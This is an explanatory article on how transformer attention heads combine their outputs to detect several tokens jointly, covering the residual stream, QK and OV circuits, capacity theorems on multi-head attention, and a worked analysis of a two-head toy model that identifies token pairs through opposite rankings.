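# How attention heads in transformers work together to detect several tokens

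## What is an attention head, and how are the outputs of several heads combined?

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would fit next. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one place in the text to another. Each head uses its own weights to take a weighted average over the tokens so far, and a layer often has a dozen or more heads running in parallel.

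Many predictions depend on more than one earlier token. For example, "mind" is likely after "keep these dates in", but neither "keep" nor "in" alone would make it likely. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, studies how several heads jointly produce such a prediction. The explanation starts with the fact that the heads in a layer work separately and the network adds up their outputs.

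### The residual stream and the logits

The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, from a learned table. The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every attention head and MLP (multilayer perceptron, the block of artificial neurons that follows the heads in each layer) adds its output to the stream. Because none of them overwrites it, a head or an MLP can remove information only by adding the negative of what an earlier layer added. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some of them do this.

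After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, the model's scores for the possible next tokens. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, each logit is a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP and the original embedding. This makes it meaningful to speak of one head's contribution to a prediction. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the full decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

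LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before each component takes it as input, and again before the unembedding. All of its operations are linear except the division by the stream's standard deviation. This division scales every contribution by the same factor, so the result is still a sum of the separate contributions, but the factor depends on everything in the stream.

### One head, step by step

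Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. A head at position $n$ computes its output in four steps.

1. It multiplies its own stream by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_n = W_Q x_n$. It multiplies the stream at every visible position by $W_K$ to get keys, $k_i = W_K x_i$. In a language model of the GPT type, the visible positions are $n$ itself and the earlier ones.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the query. This gives the scores $s(n,i)$.
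3. A softmax turns the scores into weights, $A(n,i) = e^{s(n,i)} / \sum_{j \le n} e^{s(n,j)}$. These weights are never negative and they sum to one. They are the head's attention pattern, and "the head attends to a token" means that the token's weight is large.
4. It multiplies the stream at each visible position by $W_V$ to get values, averages the values with the weights from step 3, and multiplies the average by $W_O$, which brings it back to the full width of the stream.

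The head then adds the result to the stream at position $n$. Queries, keys and values have fewer dimensions than the stream. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the stream had 768 dimensions, while the queries, keys and values in each of the 12 heads had 64.

The four matrices act only in two pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ is enough to compute the scores, and it is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given where it attends. The OV circuit acts only on the attended token. The token at position $n$ can change how much weight the head gives to "keep", but for a given weight, the contribution from "keep" to the head's output is the same regardless of the token at position $n$.

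In a single-layer model, one can read the OV circuit directly in terms of tokens. The matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding table, gives how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, which limits how much of it one can read directly. Attention scores can also depend on the distance between tokens, in which case the head has a positional kernel, the attention pattern it would show if every token were the same.

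### Adding the heads together

The usual textbook description of a layer hides the addition. It stacks the averaged values of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one cuts the large matrix into a block per head, the product is exactly the sum of each block times its own head's vector. With $A_h$ and $W_{OV,h}$ for the attention pattern and OV matrix of head $h$, the attention layer's output at position $n$ is

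$$\text{out}(n) = \sum_{h} \sum_{i \le n} A_h(n,i)\, W_{OV,h}\, x_i$$

All the heads in a layer read the same $x_i$, the residual stream before the layer, so no head's attention weights or values depend on what another head in that layer computes. The layer adds the heads' outputs together without gating or comparing them.

This limits what the sum can compute. Suppose that one head's output depends only on whether token A is in the text, and another's only on whether B is. Adding A to the text then changes a given logit by the same amount whether or not B is already there. If the logit represented "A and B", adding A would change it only when B was present. So adding the outputs of two such heads cannot compute "A and B", "A or B", or any threshold. These require a non-linear step, either inside a head or after the sum.

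The softmax inside a head is non-linear. If a head scores one token at 0 and another at 3, the second gets 95% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 5 reduces the second token's share to 12%, although nothing about the second token has changed. The head's output about one token therefore carries some information about which other tokens are present. In attention-only models, ignoring LayerNorm, the softmax is the only non-linearity. Elhage and colleagues suggest recording every attention pattern on a first run and holding the patterns fixed on a second, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

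After the heads' outputs are summed, later steps can make the effect of one head's output depend on another's. A neuron in the following MLP can stay near zero until its input passes a certain level, so if each of two heads supplies half of that input, the neuron activates only when both do. LayerNorm rescales the whole sum by a common factor, so the effect of one output depends on the size of the others. A head in a later layer can also use an earlier head's output to determine where it attends. For example, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. They can do this because a first-layer head has already copied each token's identity one position forward. Finally, choosing the token with the highest logit can depend on both heads. If a rival token has a logit of +3 and each of two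 heads gives the right token +2, the right token is chosen only when both heads contribute.

*Multi-Token Attention* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture so that heads no longer compute their attention weights separately. Its motivating example is finding a sentence that mentions both "Alice" and "rabbit". One ordinary head can find "Alice" and another "rabbit", but nothing in the layer compares where the two attend, so the sum of their outputs can show that both words occur without showing that they occur in the same sentence. The new design lets attention scores at nearby positions affect one another. It also mixes the attention weights of grouped heads, so one head's new pattern might be $w_{11}A_1 + w_{12}A_2$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the original patterns of two heads in the group.

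In a toy task, the model was given blocks of five random letters, then two question letters, and had to output the block containing both. Ordinary transformers had an average error rate of 52% over three training runs, compared with 0.1% for the new design. The standard deviation across the ordinary runs was 43 points, which suggests that standard attention can do the task but learns it unreliably. The test used only the new design's mixing of nearby positions, not its mixing across heads, so it provides little evidence about how much heads lose by working separately.

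### Tasks that depend on several tokens

In a multi-token detection task, the correct output depends on the joint presence, order or count of two or more tokens in the context. This definition covers several rather different problems.

The simplest case is an unordered pair of tokens. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small model trained on sequences of integers such as "3 … 4 0". The correct output at the 0 depends on which two signal tokens came earlier, here 3 and 4, but not on their order. With four signal tokens and repeats allowed, there are ten such pairs, each with its own answer.

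In a skip-trigram, an earlier token and the current token together predict the next token. For example, "keep … in" predicts "mind", and "keep … at" predicts "bay". Any number of words can come between the first two tokens. These two tokens have different roles, since the second is always at the position where the model makes its prediction.

Position matters more when detecting a phrase of adjacent tokens. "She moved to New York" contains the phrase "New York", while "York has a new mayor" has much the same words but not the phrase. To tell these apart, the model needs information at "York" about the token directly before it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes previous-token heads, which supply this information. Such a head copies the preceding token's identity forward and writes it in a separate form that means roughly "the previous token was New", so the stream at "York" holds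 the identities of both tokens and keeps them distinct.

Count comparison depends on how often each token occurs. In "b a a b a", the correct output is "a", because "a" occurs three times and "b" twice. Changing one "a" to "b" makes "b" the correct output. Both letters are present in either case, so the model can't determine the answer from presence alone.

Many tokens can together indicate a topic even when none of them is decisive. For example, "The keeper dived, the referee checked his watch and the crowd behind the goal went quiet" is about football, although "keeper" could also mean a zookeeper and "goal" a sales target. Similarly, pronouns and verb endings scattered through a passage show whether it is in the first person or the past tense. Elhage and colleagues remark that a whole head is unwieldy for detecting such properties, since it has dozens of dimensions for moving information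 and the task needs very few.

Addition suits some of these tasks much better than others. When detecting a topic, each word contributes a little evidence, and the total is close to the right answer. Comparing counts is similar, since each "a" adds to the total and each "b" subtracts from it. The pair, the skip-trigram and the phrase each require an "and" of several conditions, which a sum alone cannot compute.

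### Reinforcing and cancelling

A small example with invented numbers shows how the highest logit can provide that help. The prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of", and the next token has three candidates. One head attends to "Colosseum" and raises the logits of things connected with it, while the other attends to "country" and raises the logits of countries.

| Effect on the logit of | Italy | Rome | Spain |
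|---|---|---|---|
| Head attending to "Colosseum" | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Head attending to "country" | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Sum | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Either head alone leaves Italy tied with another candidate at 47%. Together they raise Italy to 79%, because each head supports two candidates and Italy is the only one that both support. Neither head has computed "connected with the Colosseum and also a country".

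Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found heads of both sorts in Pythia-2.8b, an openly available language model, along with heads that do both jobs and MLPs that add to the total. They call the general pattern the additive motif. Several components each raise the correct answer's score in distinct ways, and their outputs reinforce one another on that answer even when no single component would rank it first.

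Two heads interfere constructively when their outputs push the quantity of interest in the same direction. They interfere destructively when their outputs push it in opposite directions and partly or completely cancel. For example, if the head attending to "country" in the table gave Italy −2 instead of +2, the two heads' outputs for Italy would cancel completely. Italy's total would drop to 0 while Rome and Spain stayed at +2, and Italy's probability would fall to 6%. Destructive interference can also correct an error, as the −2 would have done if the head attending to "Colosseum" had been wrong to give Italy +2.

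Whether two heads reinforce or oppose each other depends on the quantity of interest. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a raw logit can be misleading. Chughtai and colleagues therefore subtract the average before they judge whether a component helps. When we subtract the average over the three candidates in the original table, each head contributes +0.67 to Italy, so the two still reinforce each other. On Rome they now oppose each other, with contributions of +0.67 and −1.33. If we instead measure Italy's lead over Rome, there is no interference of either kind, because the head attending to "Colosseum" contributes nothing to that lead and the other head contributes all of it.

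"Interference" also has a second, unrelated use in this field. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that represent more features (properties of the input, each with its own direction in the vector space) than they have dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. The paper calls this unwanted noise interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) extends the word to the spurious connections that this crowding creates between features, which it treats as essentially noise. The adding and cancelling of head outputs is different, because it can be how a model gets the right answer. *Gated Attention Blocks*, another LessWrong post, calls this adding and cancelling "constructive and destructive interference". The phrase "attention superposition"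 connects the two uses. It refers to the hypothesis that a layer carries out more attention functions than it has heads by spreading each function over several of them.

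## When does detecting several tokens take more than one head?

The claim that a task "needs" several heads can mean that one head can't do the task, however large it is. It can also mean that several heads can do it with fewer dimensions or parameters than one head would need, or that training tends to reach a solution with several heads even where one would be enough. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others, and the pair task from the previous section shows how much the claims can differ.

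### Telling ten pairs apart with one head

In the pair task, exactly two signal tokens, drawn from four with repeats allowed, come before the final token. Suppose a single head with four dimensions has value vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) for signal token 1, (0, 1, 0, 0) for token 2, and so on. The head gives every signal token the same high score and every other token a very low one, so its output $x$ is the average of two value vectors. It is (½, ½, 0, 0) for the pair (1,2) and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the pair (1,1). Each of the ten pairs has a different average.

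The model must then turn $x$ into ten logits, with the right pair's logit the highest. If $c$ is the average that belongs to a pair, let that pair's logit be

$$2\,x \cdot c - |c|^2$$

This equals $|x|^2 - |x - c|^2$. Since $|x|^2$ is the same for all ten pairs, the pair whose average is closest to $x$ gets the highest logit. That is always the right pair, because its average is $x$.

| Signal tokens in the text | Logit of (1,2) | Logit of (1,1) | Logit of (1,3) | Logit of (3,4) |
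|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The right pair leads by 0.5 in both rows, and the same is true for the other eight pairs. Multiplying the logits by 20 makes the lead 10, which gives the right pair more than 99.9% of the probability. Without the term $-|c|^2$, a text with 1 and 2 would leave (1,2), (1,1) and (2,2) tied. The model can supply this constant through the final token, which is the same in every text.

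Each logit is still only a sum of one contribution per signal token, plus a constant. As in the Colosseum example, choosing the highest logit completes the detection, but here a single head supplies both contributions.

A single head can do this task with one dimension instead of four. If the four signal tokens have the values −3, −2, 1 and 3 on a line, the ten averages are still all different and the same formula works. But the averages are much closer together, so the head needs much larger weights and more precise arithmetic. For the correct pair's logit to always be at least 10 higher than any other, the logits for a single text must span as much as 1,440, compared with 40 for the four-dimensional head.

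### Competition for attention

When a head gives more weight to one token, it has less to give the others. Its output is a weighted average, so if it attends equally to all signal tokens, the output depends on their proportions and not their number. For example, it produces the same output for "1 2" as for "1 1 2 2". Irrelevant tokens also take up more of the attention as a text gets longer. To keep 99% of the attention on two signal tokens, their scores must exceed the others' scores by 6.2 when there are ten other tokens and by 10.8 when there are a thousand.

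Competition also lets a head respond to combinations of tokens, which has led to disagreement about how to describe one-layer models. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of bigrams (in which the current token alone predicts the next) and skip-trigrams, and they read both from the weights without running the model. This description would be false as a claim of mathematical equivalence. A language with four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, is enough to show this. The model sees the first three letters and must predict the fourth.

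In a sum of skip-trigrams, each letter adds its own fixed amount to T's lead over F. The lead must be positive after AC and BD, and negative after AD and BC. But AC and BD together contain the same four letters as AD and BC, so the leads after AC and BD must have the same total as the leads after AD and BC, and that total cannot be both positive and negative.

Two attention heads can solve the task:

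- The first head scores B far above C and D, and scores C and D far above A and Q. If the string starts with B, the head attends to B and writes nothing. If the string starts with A, it attends to the second letter, and writes T for C and F for D.
- The second head does the reverse. It attends to A and writes nothing if A is present. Otherwise it writes F for C and T for D.

The same example shows that one head can be too few, whatever its width. A single head's effect on T's lead is a weighted sum divided by the total weight. The total weight is always positive, so dividing by it doesn't change the lead's sign. Each letter adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum, which leads to the same contradiction as before. Adding a constant to the lead doesn't help, because the normalized weights sum to one and the constant can be part of every token's value. This argument ignores LayerNorm and assumes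 that the head's output goes straight to the logits. If an MLP follows the layer, one head is enough, because the head can produce a different average for each string and the MLP can assign any answer to each average.

One reply to the equivalence objection is that the skip-trigrams still exist but compete. Each has a score from the QK circuit and an effect from the OV circuit, and one with a high score can block another. Similarly, each protein has its own tendency to bind to a given site, but one that binds strongly can keep a weaker one out. In the first head above, the skip-trigram for "B … Q" blocks the one for "C … Q".

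Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how much a reader can understand from the tables of weights. The entry "C … Q, then T" describes the first head's behaviour only in texts without B, so interpreting the tables also requires knowing which tokens occur together. A four-string language can't settle the empirical question of how much this matters in a one-layer model trained on ordinary text.

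### Pairs, triples and phrases

The four strings involve particular tokens in fixed places. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies the case where any token might match any other. The input is a sequence of $N$ whole numbers from 1 to $M$. In the pair task, Match2, the output at each position is 1 if the number there and some number in the sequence add up to a multiple of $M$, and 0 otherwise.

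One head with three dimensions can compute Match2 for every such input. The theorem assumes an MLP before the head and another after it, numerical precision of about $\log M$ bits, and an $M$ that grows no faster than a power of $N$. The first MLP turns each number $x$ into an angle, $2\pi x/M$. The attention score between two positions is a large constant times the cosine of the sum of their angles, which is highest when the numbers match. The construction also adds a blank token for the head to attend to when there is no match.

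Match3 asks the same question about triples: are there two numbers in the sequence that, together with the number at the current position, add up to a multiple of $M$? For large $N$ and any $M \ge N+1$, no single attention layer can compute this on every input if

$$m\,p\,H \le \frac{cN}{\log\log N}$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions per head, $p$ the number of bits of precision, $H$ the number of heads and $c$ a fixed constant. The result holds even if the MLPs can compute any function of one position's vector. To prove it, Sanford and colleagues divide the input between two people. If a small layer could solve Match3, the two people could exchange a short message and find out whether two sets overlap, but that problem is known to require a long message.

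The bound applies to the product of heads, dimensions and bits, so doubling the number of heads helps no more than doubling the width of each. Match3 is therefore hard for a whole layer, not just for a single head. It is also much harder than checking whether a text contains three particular words, because one head can attend to just those words and an MLP can then tell from the average which of them are present.

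Triples are easier to detect when their members are close together. If the two partners must be adjacent, two layers with one three-dimensional head each are enough. The first layer adds neighbouring numbers and the second applies the Match2 construction. If all three numbers must lie within $K$ positions of each other, one head can do the task with a width proportional to $K \log N$. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language models can link a subject, verb and object because these words are usually close together and the model can first join two of them.

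For unrestricted triples, they conjecture that extra layers do not help unless the model's depth, width or precision grows as a power of $N$. In experiments in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025), standard attention did worse on a version of Match3 than two designs built for three-way interactions, even as data and depth increased. This fits the conjecture, although a model can fail to learn a task it has the capacity to do.

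Several heads are useful for detecting a phrase because its tokens must appear in a particular order. A convolution, the standard operation for finding local patterns in images, applies a different weight matrix to each neighbour in a small window and adds the results. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, prove that $s^2$ heads can reproduce any convolution with an $s \times s$ window, provided that the attention scores can use a relative position encoding of at least three dimensions and the convolution has no more output channels than each head has dimensions. In their construction, each head puts all of its attention on one neighbour, and its OV circuit applies that neighbour's weight matrix.

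In one dimension, $K$ heads can cover a window of $K$ tokens. To detect "New York City", one head attends two tokens back, another attends one token back, and a third attends to the current token. The OV circuits can then add to the phrase's score for "New" only when it is two tokens back, and for "York" only when it is one token back. The residual stream already holds the current token, so two heads will often be enough. The heads' contributions are still summed, as in a convolution, so a later step has to check that all three parts are present.

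If one head attended equally to the two earlier tokens, it would apply the same OV circuit to both. Its output would then be the same for "York New City" as for "New York City", unless the token vectors also contained their positions, as they do in the construction for nearby triples. There, the first MLP puts each number in a slot that depends on its position, so one wide head can average the whole window without losing the order. The convolution theorem shows that $K$ heads are enough, but it doesn't rule out using fewer.

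The number of heads also depends on how much information each token vector already contains. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) gives a formula for the number of heads needed when an image's tokens are square patches. A 5 × 5 window requires 25 heads if each token is a single pixel, but nine if each token is a patch 16 pixels wide.

### When several heads are cheaper

Suppose a model must find the largest and smallest numbers in a list and add them. Two heads can each attend to one of the numbers, whereas a single head has to pack information about both into one average. Detecting whether two tokens are present is similar, because whether A appears in the text can be written as the maximum, over all positions, of a function that is 1 for A and 0 for any other token.

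Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, study tasks that combine $D$ quantities of this kind. Each is the minimum of a smooth function over at least a quarter of the $T$ positions. With $D$ heads of two dimensions each, one layer can get within an error $\varepsilon$ of the right answer on every input, and the number of MLP parameters grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ that does not depend on $T$. With only $s < D$ heads of $n$ dimensions, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^k$, where

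$$k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(n+1)s + 1} - 1$$

For two quantities, one two-dimensional head and 128 positions, $k$ is 6.5, so halving the error multiplies this lower bound by about 90. For 256 positions, $k$ is 14.5, and halving the error multiplies the bound by more than 20,000.

A wider head avoids much of this inefficiency. With 64 dimensions, the exponent is positive only for sequences longer than 272 positions. A head wide enough to hold the whole sequence can copy it, and the MLP can then do the task. The theorem shows that using too few narrow heads is inefficient, but it doesn't rule out doing the task with one head. It also assumes inputs that vary continuously and functions that each have a single lowest point, so it doesn't directly cover a small vocabulary of separate tokens.

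Several heads can be cheaper even when each token has only one other token to attend to. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many such relations one layer can store. With $m$ items, $m'$ relations and a stream of $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions, the total number of key dimensions across all heads must grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}$$

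For 50,000 tokens with one partner each and a stream of 768 dimensions, this is about 1,000, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out a constant factor that the bound does not specify.

The bound restricts the total but not how a model divides it among heads. Dividing it helps when token vectors overlap, as they must when 50,000 tokens share 768 dimensions, because each relation stored in a head then adds a little noise to the scores of the others. Spreading the relations over many small heads reduces this noise because each head stores fewer of them. If all the token vectors were perpendicular, one head with a number of key dimensions proportional to $\log m$ would be enough.

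Several small heads outperform one large head only if a non-linear step keeps the other heads' noise out of the result. Adler's main model takes the highest score among the heads, and a second version uses softmax. If a layer added the raw scores, many small heads would be equivalent to one large head. In Adler's experiments, the best number of heads for the main model grew in proportion to $m/d_{\text{model}}$, and several heads also beat one in a full one-layer transformer with GPT-2's embeddings. The theory covers where heads attend but not what they write. It gives a reason for a layer to have many heads, but each head could still be finding a single token on its own.

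Splitting a head into many narrow ones can also be inefficient. Yu and colleagues describe a result by Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) that the number of heads needed to find a nearest neighbour must grow exponentially if each head is too narrow.

*Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (Opazo, 2026) examines whether adding and subtracting the outputs of several heads can avoid such a requirement. Its theorem covers a form of linear attention, not the softmax attention described in the previous section. In this form, the weight between two tokens is the dot product of two feature vectors, divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. The weights can't be negative, but the heads' outputs can have either sign.

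Each token in Opazo's task is a string of $m$ bits. The overlap of two tokens is the number of places where both have a 1, and the model must output the smallest overlap between the current token and any token in the text. For a text of two tokens, one head with a single feature is enough. For three tokens, one head needs a number of features that grows exponentially with $m$. For any fixed number of heads $H$, a text of $H+2$ tokens requires a total number of features that grows exponentially with $m$, even when the heads can cancel one another. An ordinary softmax head solves the three-token task with queries and keys of $m$ dimensions, so this is a limitation of feature-based heads, which use less compute.

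Like the argument about the four strings, the proof for several heads multiplies the output by every head's total weight. With $H$ heads, the result is a polynomial of degree at most $H$ in variables that record which tokens have been swapped. Subtracting one head's output from another's can't raise that degree. According to Opazo's summary, Hsu and Xu (2026) use this step to set a minimum number of heads. A polynomial whose sign gives the right answers for the four strings must have degree at least two, so a model that reads its answer linearly from the heads needs at least two heads.

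### What training finds

None of these theorems shows which solution training will reach. There is evidence that heads in image models divide up a neighbourhood. Cordonnier and colleagues trained a six-layer model with nine heads per layer to classify small photographs. Each head's centre of attention started at a random position, and by the end of training the centres formed a grid around the current pixel. In this model, attention depended only on position, so each head could learn little more than where to attend and how widely. But the early layers also formed local grids when the model learned its position encoding. Cordonnier and colleagues did not test text, and for one-dimensional sequences they claim only that heads have the capacity to act as a convolution.

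Yu and colleagues trained one-layer models to add four different maxima, using sequences of 8 to 128 positions. With fewer than four heads, longer sequences gave larger errors. With four, the error fell to around one part in a million of the target's variance. These figures come from the best of several training runs, so they show what the model can reach rather than what it usually learns. In a text-retrieval experiment, accuracy fell as sequences got longer until the model had about 12 heads, but each additional head also made the model wider. The test with four maxima is better evidence about the number of heads, because a version with the total width held almost constant showed a similar pattern.

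Training can also need more capacity than the task itself. Opazo built a linear-attention head with 15 features that solved a set of 1,272 three-token inputs. Trained heads with 15 features made large errors, while all five with 32 features succeeded. In another experiment, Opazo divided a fixed number of features among one, two or four heads. One head had the lowest average error, although on a second sample of data its advantage over two heads could have been due to chance.

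In the pair-task model described on LessWrong, each of the two heads had enough dimensions to identify all ten pairs alone, but training still divided the work between them.

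## How can two heads identify a pair of tokens together?

Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe trained the pair-task model in 2023, after Anthropic had published toy models in which two heads share several skip-trigrams. In a skip-trigram, the right output for an attended token depends on the current token. In the pair task, the current token is always 0, and the right output for an attended token depends on another earlier token, which the head may not be attending to.

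### The task and the model

The model has one attention layer with two heads, and no MLP or LayerNorm. Its inputs are sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 11. Signal sequences end in 0 and contain two signal tokens, which Greenspan and Wynroe drew independently from the numbers 1 to 4. They gave each of the ten possible pairs an arbitrary answer, such as 3 for (1,4) and 7 for (3,3). The numbers from 5 to 11 are noise. Some training sequences consisted only of noise followed by a random token, so they contained nothing to learn.

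When no layer follows the heads, only the choice of the highest logit can complete the detection. In Greenspan and Wynroe's main example, each head has five dimensions and the model gets every signal text right.

### Two opposite rankings

At the final 0, each head attends almost entirely to one kind of signal token, chosen by a fixed order of preference. Head 0 attends to 2 if the text contains a 2, otherwise to 3, otherwise to 4, and to 1 only if there are no other signal tokens. Head 1 uses the reverse order (1, 4, 3, 2).

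This only requires the scores to be far enough apart. For example, if head 0's score for 3 is five points higher than its score for 4, and its scores for noise tokens are far lower than both, the 3 in "3 … 4 0" gets about 99% of the attention.

To a good approximation, each head's OV circuit then raises the logits of all pairs that contain the token the head attends to, except pairs whose other token the head would have attended to instead. For example, when head 0 attends to 3, its OV circuit raises the logits of (3,3), (3,4) and (1,3), but not (2,3), because the head would have attended to the 2 if there had been one.

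| Text | Head 0 attends to | Head 0 supports | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 supports | Supported by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 … 4 0" | 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | 4 | (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) | (3,4) |
| "3 … 3 0" | 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | 3 | (2,3), (3,3) | (3,3) |
| "1 … 2 0" | 2 | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | 1 | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) | (1,2) |

If each head adds 10 to the logits it supports, the two heads interfere constructively only on the right answer, which gets 20, while no other answer gets more than 10. In "3 … 4 0", four of the nine wrong answers get 10 and the other five get 0, so the right answer has 99.98% of the probability.

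The exceptions matter only when a token is repeated. If the two signal tokens differ, the heads attend to different ones, and only one pair contains both tokens. But in "3 … 3 0", both heads attend to 3. If each head supported all four pairs containing a 3 equally, they would tie. Head 0 leaves out (2,3), and head 1 leaves out (1,3) and (3,4), so (3,3) is the only pair that both heads support.

The trained weights don't match this description exactly. The heads also lower the logits of pairs they don't support, and they have a larger effect when few pairs are left. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher who commented on the post, noticed that head 0 slightly raises the logits of (3,3), (3,4) and (4,4) when it attends to 1, although none of these pairs can then be correct. He suggested that this offsets head 1, which strongly suppresses the same pairs.

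### What a head's choice reveals about the rest of the text

A head's OV circuit acts only on the attended token, but its output can reflect the rest of the text because the QK circuit has already compared the tokens. If head 0 attends to 4, the text contains no 2 or 3, so the pair must be (4,4) or (1,4). Training can build this information into the head's output for 4.

The lower a token ranks for head 0, the more head 0's attention to it narrows down the pair. Attention to the top-ranked token, 2, leaves all four possibilities for the other signal token. Attention to 3 leaves three, attention to 4 leaves two, and attention to 1 leaves only one, which settles the answer. Since the two signal tokens are independent and equally likely to be any of the four numbers, head 0 attends to 2 in 7 of every 16 signal texts, to 3 in 5, to 4 in 3, and to 1 in only one. Head 0 therefore usually can't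 settle the answer alone, and the other head supplies the missing information.

As with the heads for the four strings, the OV effects are therefore easy to misread on their own. Head 0's effects for 3 favour (3,4) over (2,3) only because they hardly ever influence the output when the text contains a 2. The inference also depends on the training data. In a text with one or three signal tokens, the same weights would still favour one of the ten pairs.

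### Why the rankings have to be opposite

Greenspan and Wynroe observed reversed orderings in training. A short derivation, not an experiment, shows that these orderings always work for pairs but fail for triples. The derivation assumes that each head attends only to the highest-ranked signal token present.

Let $a$ be the signal token in the text that head 0 ranks higher, and $b$ the one it ranks lower (they can be the same). Head 0 attends to $a$ and supports exactly those pairs whose higher-ranked member is $a$. Head 1 has the reverse ranking, so it attends to $b$ and supports exactly those pairs whose lower-ranked member, by head 0's ranking, is $b$. The pair of $a$ and $b$ is therefore the only one that both heads support. The argument works for any number of signal tokens, so two heads could tell apart all 5,050 possible pairs of a hundred tokens if they are wide enough to write the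 necessary effects.

One head's ranking also has to be the exact reverse of the other's. If both heads ranked 3 above 4, both would attend to the 3 in "3 … 4 0", and the output would be the same as for "3 … 3 0". To separate all the pairs, the heads have to rank every two tokens in opposite orders.

*Transformer Heads Looking for Order*, a paper from 2026, uses opposite rankings for another task: deciding whether every 0 in a string of 0s and 1s comes before every 1. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (2026) gives weights constructed by hand, not learned. If $x_i$ is the digit at position $i$ in a string of length $n$, the first head's score for that position is $in - x_i n^2$, and the second head's score is the same number with the opposite sign. The term $x_i n^2$ pushes all the 1s to the bottom of the first head's ranking, and the term $in$ favours later positions, so the first head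 finds the last 0. The second head finds the first 1. The string is in order exactly when the first 1 comes directly after the last 0. In "0 1 0 1 1", the last 0 is at position 3 and the first 1 at position 2, so the string is out of order. (Strings with only one kind of digit need a separate check.)

In that construction, one head's scores can be the exact negative of the other's, because every token is either a 0 or a 1 and there are no noise tokens to ignore. This would fail in the pair task because if one head ranked the noise tokens last, the other would rank them first. The two heads must instead rank the signal tokens in opposite orders while both rank the noise tokens last.

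Two opposite rankings are not enough to identify triples. One head attends to the highest-ranked token and the other to the lowest, so neither attends to the middle one. With head 0's order 2, 3, 4, 1, head 0 attends to the 2 and head 1 to the 1 in both "2 … 3 … 1 0" and "2 … 4 … 1 0", so the model can't distinguish the two texts. Four signal tokens make 20 unordered triples if repeats are allowed, but the two heads have only ten combinations of attended tokens.

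A third head helps if the heads rank the tokens suitably. With the orders (1, 4, 2, 3), (2, 4, 3, 1) and (3, 4, 1, 2), the three heads attend to three different tokens in every triple of distinct signal tokens. If each head supports all the triples that contain its token, only the correct triple has the support of all three heads. This stops working with five signal tokens. At least two of them would not be at the top of any ranking, and each of those two would have to outrank the other in at least two of the three rankings, which is impossible.

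Repeats are a more basic problem, because a head that attends wholly to the highest-ranked token produces the same output for "1 1 2" as for "1 2 2", however it ranks the tokens. Adding more such heads therefore never separates these two texts. Pairs avoid this problem because two different numbers in a text with two signal tokens must occur once each. To recognize triples with repeats, at least one head has to divide its attention between different tokens, so that its average reflects how often each occurs.

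### Narrower heads

Greenspan and Wynroe also trained models with narrower heads. Reversed orderings were by far the most common result overall, but in some models the two heads attended to the same tokens in different proportions. They call this split attention and saw it only when the heads had fewer than three dimensions. They suggest that three dimensions may be enough to store the signal tokens at right angles to each other. Four non-zero vectors need four dimensions to all be at right angles, but in three dimensions they can still point well away from one another, like lines from the center of a tetrahedron to its corners.

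A narrow head might split its attention because this allows more distinct outputs. A head that attends to one kind of token at a time has only four possible outputs for signal texts, however wide it is. By splitting its attention, for example giving 70% to 3 and 30% to 4, it can have a different output for each of the ten pairs. Greenspan and Wynroe found these solutions much harder to interpret and thought they might depend on details of particular texts.

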